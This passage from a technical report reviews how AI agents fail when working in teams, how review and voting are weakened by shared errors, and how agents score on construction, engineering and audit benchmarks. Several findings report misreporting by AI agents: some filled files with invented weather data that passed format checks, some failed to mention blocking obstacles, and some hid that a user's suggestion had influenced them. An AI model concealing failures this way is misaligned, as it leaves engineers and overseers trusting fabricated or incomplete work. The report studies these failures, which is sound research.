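Muku's invoice test gives similar evidence about warnings sent during the work. When Claude Opus 4.8 received only a vague notice that another agent might be editing a relevant file, the combined code failed in all 15 runs. When a planning program gave it instructions beforehand that specified exactly how the field would change and to write for the new version, the combined code worked in all 15. But Muku was testing his own tool, and the plan differed from the warning in timing as well as detail. For the three fire-door agents, a message such as "Doors beside the east stair now need a 90-minute rating" would be more useful than "The door schedule may have changed", which would leave an agent to find out what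 to do.

### Agents that serve different users

On a project, the contractor, the engineer and the suppliers may each have an agent working for their own firm. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users but draw on the same limited resource. They compared a team of agents, one for each user and able to message each other, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows results for two models in three of the four environments. The figures for the budget and the release queue are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic's calendar was already full, so its figures are shares of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced routine patient.

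| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| Software release queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before checking out. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. For Opus 5, 73% of these runs honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Mediratta and colleagues found the same weakness in coding agents,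 which often read their messages too late.

The release queue shows how a shared priority order can help. Four users each wanted a software fix merged before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the fixes needed 130 minutes on a shared testing machine that had only 105 available, so the best plan was to drop the least important fix. Agents working for separate users had little reason to volunteer their own user's fix, and they started more tests than could finish. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams 55%.

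Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's ranking of the four fixes. Opus 5 teams rose to 97%, but Sonnet 5 teams only to 67%. Sonnet 5 teams reached 95% when the researchers also instructed the owner of the last-ranked fix to stand down. The coordinator scored 79% with either model, but it had to work out the priorities from the users' messages, so the teams' higher scores do not show that a team with a ranking would beat a coordinator with one. These trials used only five runs per scenario. Appointing a lead agent without giving it any guidance reduced the teams' scores to 38% and 44%.

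On a construction project, the owner or main contractor could issue such a ranking, for instance by deciding which trade gets the space above a ceiling first. This would work only if the firms' contracts required them to follow it, since a subcontractor whose agent gives way may lose money. Using a single coordinator raises a similar problem, because every firm would have to share information with it that some would rather keep private.

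### From code to drawings and financial models

Most of this evidence comes from software. The main exception is Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, in which 224 of the 488 scenarios were legal work. One agent preparing an antitrust document listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet as not provided, without ever contacting the other agents that held them. Agents mostly asked for a missing document only when their instructions mentioned that another agent had it. In joint filings, the two sides' records sometimes did not match. Successful agents read the terms to each other before filing.

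The conditions that cause integration failures in code also exist in design and finance. Specialists work on separate files that depend on shared facts, and those facts change during the work. An architect's agent might measure heights from the ground floor while a structural engineer's agent measures them from sea level. In a financial model, one agent might forecast revenue from a March opening while another budgets for staff from June. A page that fixes the units, reference levels, dates and current revision of each drawing would serve much the same purpose as Chacón Sartori's full specification. It cannot cover interfaces that are still undecided, such as the space for the deeper duct under the beam.

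Automated tests do not carry over to other fields nearly as well. Mediratta and colleagues chose code because tests can establish whether the combined work is correct, and they leave open how their findings apply to tasks without such tests. Software can detect a duct and a beam that occupy the same space, much as Git detects two edits to the same line. But it may not detect that the engineer sized the beam for a lighter air-conditioning unit than the one on the mechanical drawings, unless someone has linked the two weights. Similarly, the balance sheet in a financial model can balance even if the model contains mismatched opening dates.

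Git merges text by comparing it line by line, and it keeps every earlier version, so a developer can at least recover functions that another agent has overwritten. Git cannot usefully compare many drawings and spreadsheets this way, and staff often combine them by linking files or copying values. If an agent copies an old revenue forecast into the final model, no conflict message appears. The two agents in the Outlines project learned of their mistake as soon as the tests ran, but a firm might not learn of the missing three months of staff costs until it checks its bank statements.

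## Review, voting and mistakes that agents share

Where no automated test exists, a firm can check the work by having another agent review each step, having several agents do the same step and vote, or having a person read the result. These checks help only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent that did the work.

### What a review step changes

Anchan and Sen's formula for checks gave the reduction in the failure rate. The rate that remains is

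e(1 − q) + eqr,

where *e* is the agent's original failure rate, *q* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *r* is the chance that a retry fails.

Suppose an agent misjudges 5% of the fire doors, the reviewer catches 80% of these errors, and a quarter of the retries fail. The reviewer then misses errors on 1% of doors and retries fail on another 1%, so the error rate falls from 5% to 2%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all forty doors right rises from 13% to 45%. Perfect retries would raise it to 67%, and a perfect reviewer would raise it to 60%. In this example, the firm would gain more from improving retries, by telling the agent clearly what was wrong, than from finding a better reviewer.

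The formula assumes that a reviewer never causes correct work to become wrong. If this reviewer also sends back 10% of the correct judgements, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong the second time, the failure rate rises to about 2.5% and the chance of a fully correct list falls to 37%.

Anchan and Sen count a reviewer's tokens against the same budget as the original work, so a review is worthwhile only if it lowers the failure rate more than extra thinking by the first agent would. Review removes the most errors where errors are most common. In their hypothetical ledger, where the failure rate per step rises from about 1% to 19%, the reviewer would lower that rate by 0.6 percentage points at the start and 11 at the end.

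### Why voting has a floor

If three agents each fail 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. With nine agents the figure is 0.09%. But agents that run on the same model, or read the same notes, often fail together.

A simple way to represent this is the common-shock case. With probability *ρ*, all the agents give the same result, right or wrong, and otherwise they err independently. The majority then fails with probability

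ρε + (1 − ρ)B,

where *ε* is one agent's failure rate and *B* is the chance that most of *N* independent agents are wrong. In this case *ρ* is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. As *N* grows, *B* shrinks towards zero but *ρε* stays the same. The table gives the majority's failure rate when each agent fails 10% of the time.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
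| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 2% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of agents can do more than halve the failure rate.

Anchan and Sen warn that *ρε* is the floor only in the common-shock case, because the same correlation can arise in other ways. At a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, their more general bound puts the floor between zero and about 10%. The worst case is when the agents share a weakness on about a tenth of the tasks and each gets those wrong slightly more than half the time. A majority vote among many agents would then be wrong on all of those tasks, so voting would not reduce the failure rate.

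Agents also make the same mistakes when they work from the same flawed input. If five agents compare the doors with a requirements list that leaves out the addendum, all five will approve the six wrong doors. Running them on five different models would not help, because the list would still be missing the change.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

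The majority vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. The common-shock formula predicts 94.7%, which is close to the actual result, since the difference is about six pairs.

Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of judges,

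n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the actual number. For these three models it is 1.4. Adding weaker open-weight models gave the panel more independent evidence, because they made different mistakes. A panel of six leading models and five open-weight ones had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time. A firm that picks reviewers purely for their differences may therefore end up with a worse panel.

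Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, as an earlier panel of models showed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

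Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which makes a mistake look like a consensus. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

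Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so neither voting nor picking the best model for each problem could have got those right. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the rate, but Chen found a similar rate of 7.9% on programming tasks.

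### Asking one model again, or requiring everyone to agree

Sampling the same model several times is the cheapest form of voting, but it barely helps in deciding whether to approve or reject work. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models check facts, mathematical solutions and computer programs. Repeated answers from one model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and answers from different families of open-weight models averaged about 0.6. These figures use a measure that assumes a hidden score behind each yes-or-no vote and is usually higher than the plain correlation, so they are unsuitable for the formula above.

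Li and Hai also show that a majority vote is often the wrong rule. If approving a bad item does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more votes for approval. Setting the threshold according to these harms and the models' measured errors reduced the average loss by 16% compared with a majority vote, and about four fifths of that reduction came without accounting for correlation. For fire doors, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless query, a contractor might require every reviewer to approve.

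Shared mistakes weaken that rule as well. If two reviewers wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of bad items, both accept the same bad item at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why pairing models from different families helps less than people expect. They tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's judgements from its internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each reviewer accepts 10% of bad items, that change lowers the share that both accept only from 4.2% to 3.3%, and a less accurate reviewer could easily cancel the gain. In the tests, pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly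 worse than same-family pairs.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. A firm asks each reviewer separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "door 12 is rated for at least 90 minutes" and "door 12 is rated for less than 90 minutes". If two reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. But the check cannot detect a shared error if both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

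### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well on one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

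The MAKER system gave every move to a fresh agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each agent received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER kept sampling answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, since these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

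If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the first answer to lead by *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

An agent that is 99.9% accurate on each step would have essentially no chance of finishing the puzzle without votes. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion steps and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about 0.1%.

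This calculation depends on errors being close to independent, and they were: when Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer the same 10,000 steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. Li and Hai found that errors were correlated across repeated samples, probably because their tasks were different. GPT-4.1 mini could do every step of the puzzle and made only occasional mistakes, while a model that overlooks a bug in a program is likely to overlook it again. Even in the puzzle, a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling.

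The handoffs were also nearly perfect. Anchan and Sen calculate that a million-step job needs a handoff loss of at most about one in a million. MAKER could achieve this because the next agent needs to know only the position of the disks.

Professional work rarely has these properties. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, while an engineer often has to work out which steps a job needs. Each move in the puzzle has one correct answer, so a program can compare answers exactly, but two good descriptions of the same deviation may use different words. The puzzle's requirements also stay fixed, whereas an addendum can change a project's requirements partway through. Some project tasks are similar to the puzzle, such as copying forty fire ratings from a schedule into a table. Voting could remove random errors there, but it would not reveal that the schedule was out of date.

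Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long plan. They leave open whether important problems can always be broken into steps this small.

### Reviewing with a fresh context

A reviewer that starts a new session doesn't see the reasoning that led to a mistake, so it may be less likely to accept the mistake. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier output. The effect extended to judging code and approving software changes. It was strongest for work the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models.

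*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they corrected the same errors when a user presented them. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led to more corrections, so the models did have the ability to fix these mistakes.

These biases suggest that a fresh reviewer should catch more errors, but the direct evidence is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors across 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways. F1, in the last column, combines the share of errors caught with the share of the reviewer's findings that were right.

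| Type of review | Errors caught | Findings that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single self-review could be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both, but Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that one set of records could not be verified. Anchan and Sen also call the benefit of a fresh context plausible but not established. They propose giving the same instructions and the same work to two reviewers, one with a fresh context and one without.

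Every type of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. In the earlier fire-door example, a catch rate of 27% would lower the failure rate only from 5% to 4%. The catch rate for professional documents could be much higher or lower, because Song's errors were artificial and a program matched findings to them. About two thirds of the fresh reviewer's findings matched no planted error, so an agent that acted on all of them might also have damaged correct work.

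A fresh reviewer still needs the evidence. It is probably safest to give the reviewer the source documents and the finished list, but not the first agent's explanation.

### How much a person can check

A person may add more independent evidence than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is large, although these models are now old and the human figures come from earlier research on other questions.

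A human reviewer loses this advantage by accepting what the agent wrote. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it independently. Samsami reviews four decades of research on this bias in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*. The bias is stronger when checking takes effort, and people are less likely to check complex output. Reviewers also often lack the time, information or authority to reject a result, so their approval makes the system look controlled when it is not.

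Readers can't easily spot a wrong answer when it is well written. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The models often answered the question directly but got the law wrong. None scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. The models had no access to legal sources, so a tool that retrieves them should do better, but a reader still has to open the cited source to tell whether an answer is right.

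Samsami therefore argues that a firm should state its review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of output. Suppose an engineer needs three minutes to check a door properly and has four hours a day to do it, enough for 80 doors. If the agents produce five lists of forty doors, the engineer can check 40% of them. An engineer who catches 90% of the errors in those doors still catches only 36% of all errors. With the same 5% error rate and the same retries as before, the failure rate would be 3.7%, compared with 1.6% if the engineer checked every door. The engineer could meet a rule that a person must review everything by rushing through all 200 doors, but would have only 72 seconds for each.

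A firm can save time by having a person review only the items on which its agents disagree, but that person would never see the mistakes the agents share. In Kohli's panel, about 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Checking a random sample of the agreed items would at least show how common such mistakes are. Samsami also cites research in which deliberate friction made people rely less on automated advice. The engineer could add such friction by writing down each door's required rating before seeing the agent's answer.

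### What the output leaves out

Reviewers often miss omissions. In Song's experiment, the four types of review caught 40% to 50% of factual errors but only 13% to 20% of omissions. A reviewer can see a wrong fire rating on the page and question it, but nothing on the page shows that the agent failed to list a deviation.

Agents also fail to report problems with their own work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If an agent cannot open the addendum and checks the doors against the original schedule without saying so, its list may look complete and agree with that schedule.

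Models may also fail to report what influenced an answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven leading models would disclose that a user's suggestion had affected their answers. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the score for guessing, to 0.66, and most of the models did not mention suggestions that had influenced them. If a contractor remarks that the 60-minute doors are probably fine, a model could therefore agree because of the remark without saying so, and the contractor could mistake its answer for independent confirmation. Training improved disclosure, raising the small model Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86.

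A firm can make some omissions visible by requiring the agent to complete an entry for every door, listing the document and revision it used and writing "not checked" where it could not finish. A program can then count the entries and compare the cited documents with the harness's record of the files the agent opened. This would catch an agent that never opened the addendum but not one that opened it and overlooked the change, so someone still has to compare the ratings with the source.

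## Error rates on construction and engineering documents

Designers describe a building mainly through a drawing set, which can run to hundreds of sheets. Plans show each floor from above, sections show the building as if cut through, and details enlarge small areas such as a door frame. Short notes called callouts label parts of a drawing, and cross-references send the reader to other sheets. The specifications state the required materials and standards in words. Suppliers' submittals, such as the one for the forty fire doors, must agree with both the drawings and the specifications. A reviewer must therefore read text and drawings and find where they conflict.

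### One sheet, a drawing set or a whole project

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this kind of review. Its 196 tasks use documents from public-sector projects. Experts planted realistic defects, such as a callout that names the wrong element, a reference to a nonexistent detail or a changed value in a specification. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code. These general coding harnesses let the agents search files, extract text, turn pages into images and write programs. Each task is scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

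The table shows averages over the four models, with the range in brackets. The last column adds specialised document tools from Nomic, a company that sells AI for construction.

| Scope | Task | Number of tasks | General harness | With Nomic's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sheet | Answer technical questions about a detail | 14 | 46 (36–61) | 79 |
| One sheet | Check that titles match the details drawn | 15 | 63 (47–87) | 62 |
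| One sheet | Check that callouts match what they point to | 14 | 25 (0–43) | 29 |
| Drawing set | Find cross-references that lead nowhere | 51 | 75 (61–84) | 72 |
| Drawing set | Compare the sheet index with the sheets | 14 | 81 (71–98) | 82 |
| Drawing set | Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 71 (56–89) | 71 |
| Whole project | Find conflicts between specifications and drawings | 16 | 39 (26–55) | 59 |
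| Whole project | Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75 (67–83) | 94 |
| Whole project | Review a submittal | 36 | 13 (7–17) | 19 |

In the general harnesses, agents scored highest on tasks of intermediate scope, averaging 76 on the three drawing-set tasks, compared with 45 on the three single-sheet tasks and 42 on the three project tasks. Most of the drawing-set work is matching sheet numbers and titles, which an agent can do by searching text. To check a callout, however, it has to follow a thin line from the words to the right part of the drawing.

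These results weaken one argument for bounded agents. Checking callouts on one sheet is a very narrow task, yet the models scored between 0 and 43 on it. Giving each sheet to a separate agent would shorten each agent's context but would not make the lines easier to follow.

### Lost sheets, missed lines and false findings

Mankodiya and colleagues found that agents often failed before they reached the engineering question, because they could not find the relevant sheet, detail or document. In 77% of runs, the agent used a program that extracts text from PDFs. The extracted text is easy to search by keyword but loses most of the layout, so the agent may find a door number without knowing which door it labels.

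Of the fourteen callout tasks, two contained a defect that an agent could catch from the text alone, ten required it to trace the drawing, and two had no defect. Agents scored 100% on the text defects, over only eight runs, and 5% on the visual ones, over forty. Even with so few runs, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 100% figure probably comes from runs with Nomic's tools, since Opus 4.6 scored zero on callouts without them. Agents in Codex converted pages to images in 96% of runs, compared with 32% for those in Claude Code, but the extra images did not improve results on visual tasks.

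Agents did worst on submittal review, the task closest to the fire-door check. No model scored above 23.1, even with the specialised tools, and agents reported many problems that did not exist. The answer key may explain some of the low score, because deciding which deviations matter takes professional judgement and good reviewers can disagree. But a contractor would still have to investigate each false finding, which could use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

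A single score also does not show which kind of mistake an agent makes. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026), which reuses the AEC-Bench tasks, counts wrongly passed and wrongly failed items separately. Its checker can also answer "missing information" or "uncertain" instead of guessing.

### Specialised tools in a general harness

Nomic's tools turn a drawing set into structured data that records the text, its position on the page and the links between sheets. The model and the harness are the same with or without the tools, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of better document access. With the tools, average scores rose by 32 points on questions about details, 21 on conflicts between specifications and drawings, and 19 on finding the right drawing. All four models improved on the first two tasks.

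The tools did little to improve visual work. Scores for detail titles and broken cross-references fell slightly. The paper also reports an average loss of 3.6 points on callouts, but the scores in its table average to a gain of 3.6. That gain came entirely from Opus 4.6, which rose from 0 to 35.7, while two models got worse and one stayed the same. Mankodiya and colleagues suggest that the structured data can give an agent more text to read without helping it follow a line on a drawing.

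Most of the team, including the lead author, work for Nomic, so the company has an interest in the result. The team ran each task only once per model and setup, which leaves pass^k unknown and makes small differences unreliable. With twelve navigation tasks, one more success adds about 8 points. The team released the tasks and scoring code, so others can repeat the test.

Nomic also built a complete agent for construction work. Its announcement of the benchmark, *AEC-Bench* (2026), reports that the agent scored 70.6 on single sheets, 88.3 across drawing sets and 62.0 across projects, and ranks it first in all three. But each rival score is an average of two models run in the same harness. GPT-5.4 alone averaged 90 across drawing sets in plain Codex, and 64 across projects in Codex with Nomic's tools. The specialised agent therefore clearly beat the best general setup only on single sheets.

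### Counting doors and reading figures

In *AECV-Bench* (January 2026), Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues found the same divide between text and symbols. They asked ten models to count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, counted doors correctly on 39% of plans and windows on 34%. It did better on bedrooms (89%) and toilets (82%), probably because plans often label those rooms in words. On a separate set of 192 questions about drawings, the best models answered up to 95% of the text-reading questions correctly. Each question used a single image, so the benchmark did not test whether models can follow information across sheets.

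Newer models still handle symbols poorly. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026), published in November, contains 1,574 counting questions on floor plans, circuits, mechanical drawings and molecules.

| Model | Floor-plan symbols | Doors | All drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 39% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 41% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 34% | 51.9% |

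The door scores are similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, but they don't show that progress has stopped. Li and colleagues asked the models to count particular kinds of door, such as bedroom doors, which is harder than counting every door. They also ran Opus 5 without reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, so the models might score higher with other settings.

Training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, specifically to count symbols raised its overall accuracy from 49.3% to 54.3%, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. But its accuracy on floor-plan symbols, which matter most for a building, rose only from 12% to 14%. Giving a different small model a zoom tool raised its overall score from 24.0% to 31.5% but lowered its scores on both kinds of floor-plan question.

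A correct total can also hide mistakes. If a model misses one door and counts a cupboard as a door, the errors cancel out. An estimator who uses agents for a quantity take-off should therefore ask them to mark each item on the drawing, so that a person can check the marks instead of only the total.

Models also struggle to combine what they see with engineering knowledge. *MMArch* (Du, An et al., 2026) contains 1,212 questions about figures from research papers. GPT-5.5 answered 51.7% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 51.1%, while a panel of architects and engineers averaged 94.6%. The models already had the right figures, so none of their errors came from opening the wrong sheet. More than a third of the failures came from combining evidence and principles incorrectly. The gap overstates the models' weakness on ordinary questions, because *MMArch* excludes any question that a test model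 solved in at least five of eight attempts. It also limits answers to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning.

### Calculations and building codes

Structural calculations are easier to check than document review, because software can test whether a proposed beam bends too far or carries too much stress. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, used such software on 44 small design problems. They compared a single prompt, one agent with tools and a team of five agents with separate roles, all running on DeepSeek V4.

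Each of the three arrangements produced designs that met the code in 56.8% of runs, so dividing the job into roles gave no measurable benefit. The team passed every simple beam and cantilever but failed every truss and frame. Luo and colleagues then told the team the size of each violation and the direction of the necessary change, such as making the section deeper, and the compliance rate rose to 98.6%. The remaining failures were all frames whose basic layout needed to change, and the system marked them as failed.

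This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to comparing one agent with several on engineering work. It is much stronger evidence for the external check than for the division into roles. However, Luo and colleagues did not give the single agent the same repair loop, so their experiment doesn't show whether a single agent with that loop would also have reached 98.6%.

Using another language model as the checker is also not enough. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that proposes changes to a building's structure, and used a physics simulation to accept or reject them. When a language model made that decision instead, 58.43% of the accepted designs violated the building code.

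They also compared their specialised agent with four general harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, using four models and giving every system the same limit on simulation runs. The specialised agent passed the code checks in 77% to 91% of attempts, depending on the model, while Claude Code passed in 54% to 87%. The specialised agent's main advantage was consistency across models. With Kimi K3, it passed in all three attempts on 75% of problems, compared with 25% for Claude Code. But with GLM 5.2 Fast, Claude Code did better, by 81% to 64%.

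A design could pass those checks and still be unsound. The researchers then tested each building against recorded earthquakes and detailed wind loads that the agents had not seen, and checked whether its beams had practical proportions. In the main comparison, no system passed everything in more than 36% of attempts.

Specialised instructions can matter more than a specialised harness. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on structural analysis, from a written request to a finished report. With only generic structural instructions, 22.0% of runs succeeded. Most runs produced a structural model, but it matched the reference in only a quarter of all runs. When agents could also choose instructions and checks written for particular structures, such as trusses or steel frames, 82.9% of runs succeeded. Some of this gain may come from instructions that tell the agents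 what kind of output the benchmark expects, since the same team designed both.

The researchers also put the same tools into OpenClaw, a general agent harness. With GLM-5.2, it succeeded in 96.7% of runs, compared with 97.3% for their own system, but took almost twice as long. A firm that already uses a general assistant may therefore get most of the benefit of a dedicated product by adding engineering tools and instructions.

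Performance fell when agents had to build the structural model from an image or a CAD (computer-aided design) file. They succeeded in 53.2% of runs, but in all three attempts on only 32.7% of tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with rates of 76.7% per run and 56.0% across all three attempts, so testing it only once per task would have made it look much more dependable than it was.

### Computer-aided design and unclear requests

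In mechanical CAD, an agent may have to produce a part that an engineer can later modify. *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, by Chen, Xia and Mao of gNucleus AI (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 84.66% when it rebuilt parts from engineering drawings, but 61.03% over all 100 tasks, which also included creating and editing parts from written descriptions. These scores give partial credit for similar shapes and dimensions, so they do not mean that 85% of the parts were ready to make. *A Hierarchical Benchmark for Physics-Verified Parametric CAD Generation*, by Singh and Dubey, uses a stricter test that also checks whether a part still works when its dimensions change and whether it satisfies the relevant physics. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 22 of 40 tasks.

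*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, from tests of agents on eight tasks from completed building-engineering projects, such as predicting occupancy or tuning a thermal model to measured data. The agents, which ran on models including Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 78 out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers who had done the work. An agent took 9 minutes on average, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 hours. The agents met every requirement in 79% of runs. The engineers' success rate was 100% by design, because the team accepted a task only if the engineer's own result passed.

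Those scores depended on a carefully written request. When agents received the engineers' original requests, only 5% of runs succeeded. After a language model questioned each engineer about the inputs, outputs and scoring, the success rate on matched runs rose to 76%. The questioning took a median of 65 minutes of the engineer's time. Many of the failures on the original requests involved reasonable engineering in the wrong format, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones.

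Advice about how to do the work, by contrast, lowered the success rate from 79% to 68%. On a heat-pump task, 15 of 18 agents that received the engineer's method followed it exactly and reproduced the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven runs, agents looked more closely at the errors, found an operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. Firms may therefore get better results from a bounded agent if they specify the output precisely and leave the method open, although eight tasks are too few to be sure.

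Some agents also concealed failures. In nine runs, agents that could not reach a weather service filled the required files with placeholder values. The files passed the format checks and earned half marks. An engineer who checked only that every file was present would have accepted invented weather data.

### The missing comparison

None of these benchmarks compares one agent with several on a whole construction project. AEC-Bench covers project documents but varies the tools rather than the number of agents. Luo and colleagues vary the number of agents, but only on structures no larger than a four-storey frame. Neither tests whether separate agents for the architect, structural engineer and mechanical engineer would produce drawings that fit together, although researchers have measured similar integration failures in software.

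The existing scores are also a poor guide to how many defects would remain in a real project. Experts chose which defects to plant in AEC-Bench, so its tasks do not reflect how often designers make each mistake. AEC-Bench did not measure human reviewers on the same tasks, and the models it tested date from before mid-2026. The later benchmarks include newer models, but they mostly test separate drawings, parts or calculations.

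*CivilCADBench* (2026) is a possible starting point for comparing one agent with several. In one of its tasks, an agent receives all 5 to 14 pages of a civil-engineering drawing set and must recreate each page as an editable file, with identical values wherever the same beam or slab recurs. Researchers could give the whole set to one agent, then give each page to a separate agent, with the same tools and total computation. Over repeated runs, they could measure how often each arrangement gets every page right and how often the pages disagree. To resemble a project, the test would also need a design change after the agents have started work.

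## Error rates in finance, accounting and audit

Financial records should suit language models better than construction drawings do, because most of the evidence is text and numbers. An auditor checks a company's reported figures against invoices, bank statements and contracts, and records each test in a workpaper, a spreadsheet that sets out the procedure, evidence and conclusion. A more senior auditor then reviews the workpaper.

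### Three scores for the same audit work

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 audit workpapers for six invented companies, with an average of 179 files per company. The agents received the audit plan, the assessed risks and a template that specified the procedures, so people had already set the scope of each task. Each model attempted every workpaper eight times, in a simple harness whose only tool ran shell commands. Each workpaper had about ten scored criteria. The table shows six of the models.

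| Model | Criteria met | Attempts fully correct | Tasks correct in all eight attempts | Tasks correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 69.2% | 44.4% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.8% | 65.8% | 31.1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.1% | 47.2% | 18% | 64% |
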